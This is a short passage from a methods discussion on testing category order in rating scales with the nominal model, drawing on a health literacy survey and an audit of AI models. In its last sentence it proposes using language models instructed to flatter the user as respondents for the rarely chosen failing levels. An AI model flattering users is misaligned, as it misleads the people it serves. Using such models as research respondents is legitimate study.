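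The order of options that almost nobody picks is also hard to test. *Measuring Comprehensive, General Health Literacy in the General Adult Population* used the nominal model to check a questionnaire in several countries. In Portugal, where at least two thirds of respondents answered "easy" to each item, every item appeared to have disordered categories. In several countries, fewer than 1 percent of respondents chose "very difficult" on some items. The audit has the same problem at the failing end of its scales. GPT-5 averaged 1.25, so at most one in 12 of its answers can have been a 4 or a 5. To test the order of the upper levels, a researcher would need respondents that choose them, such as language models instructed to flatter the user.
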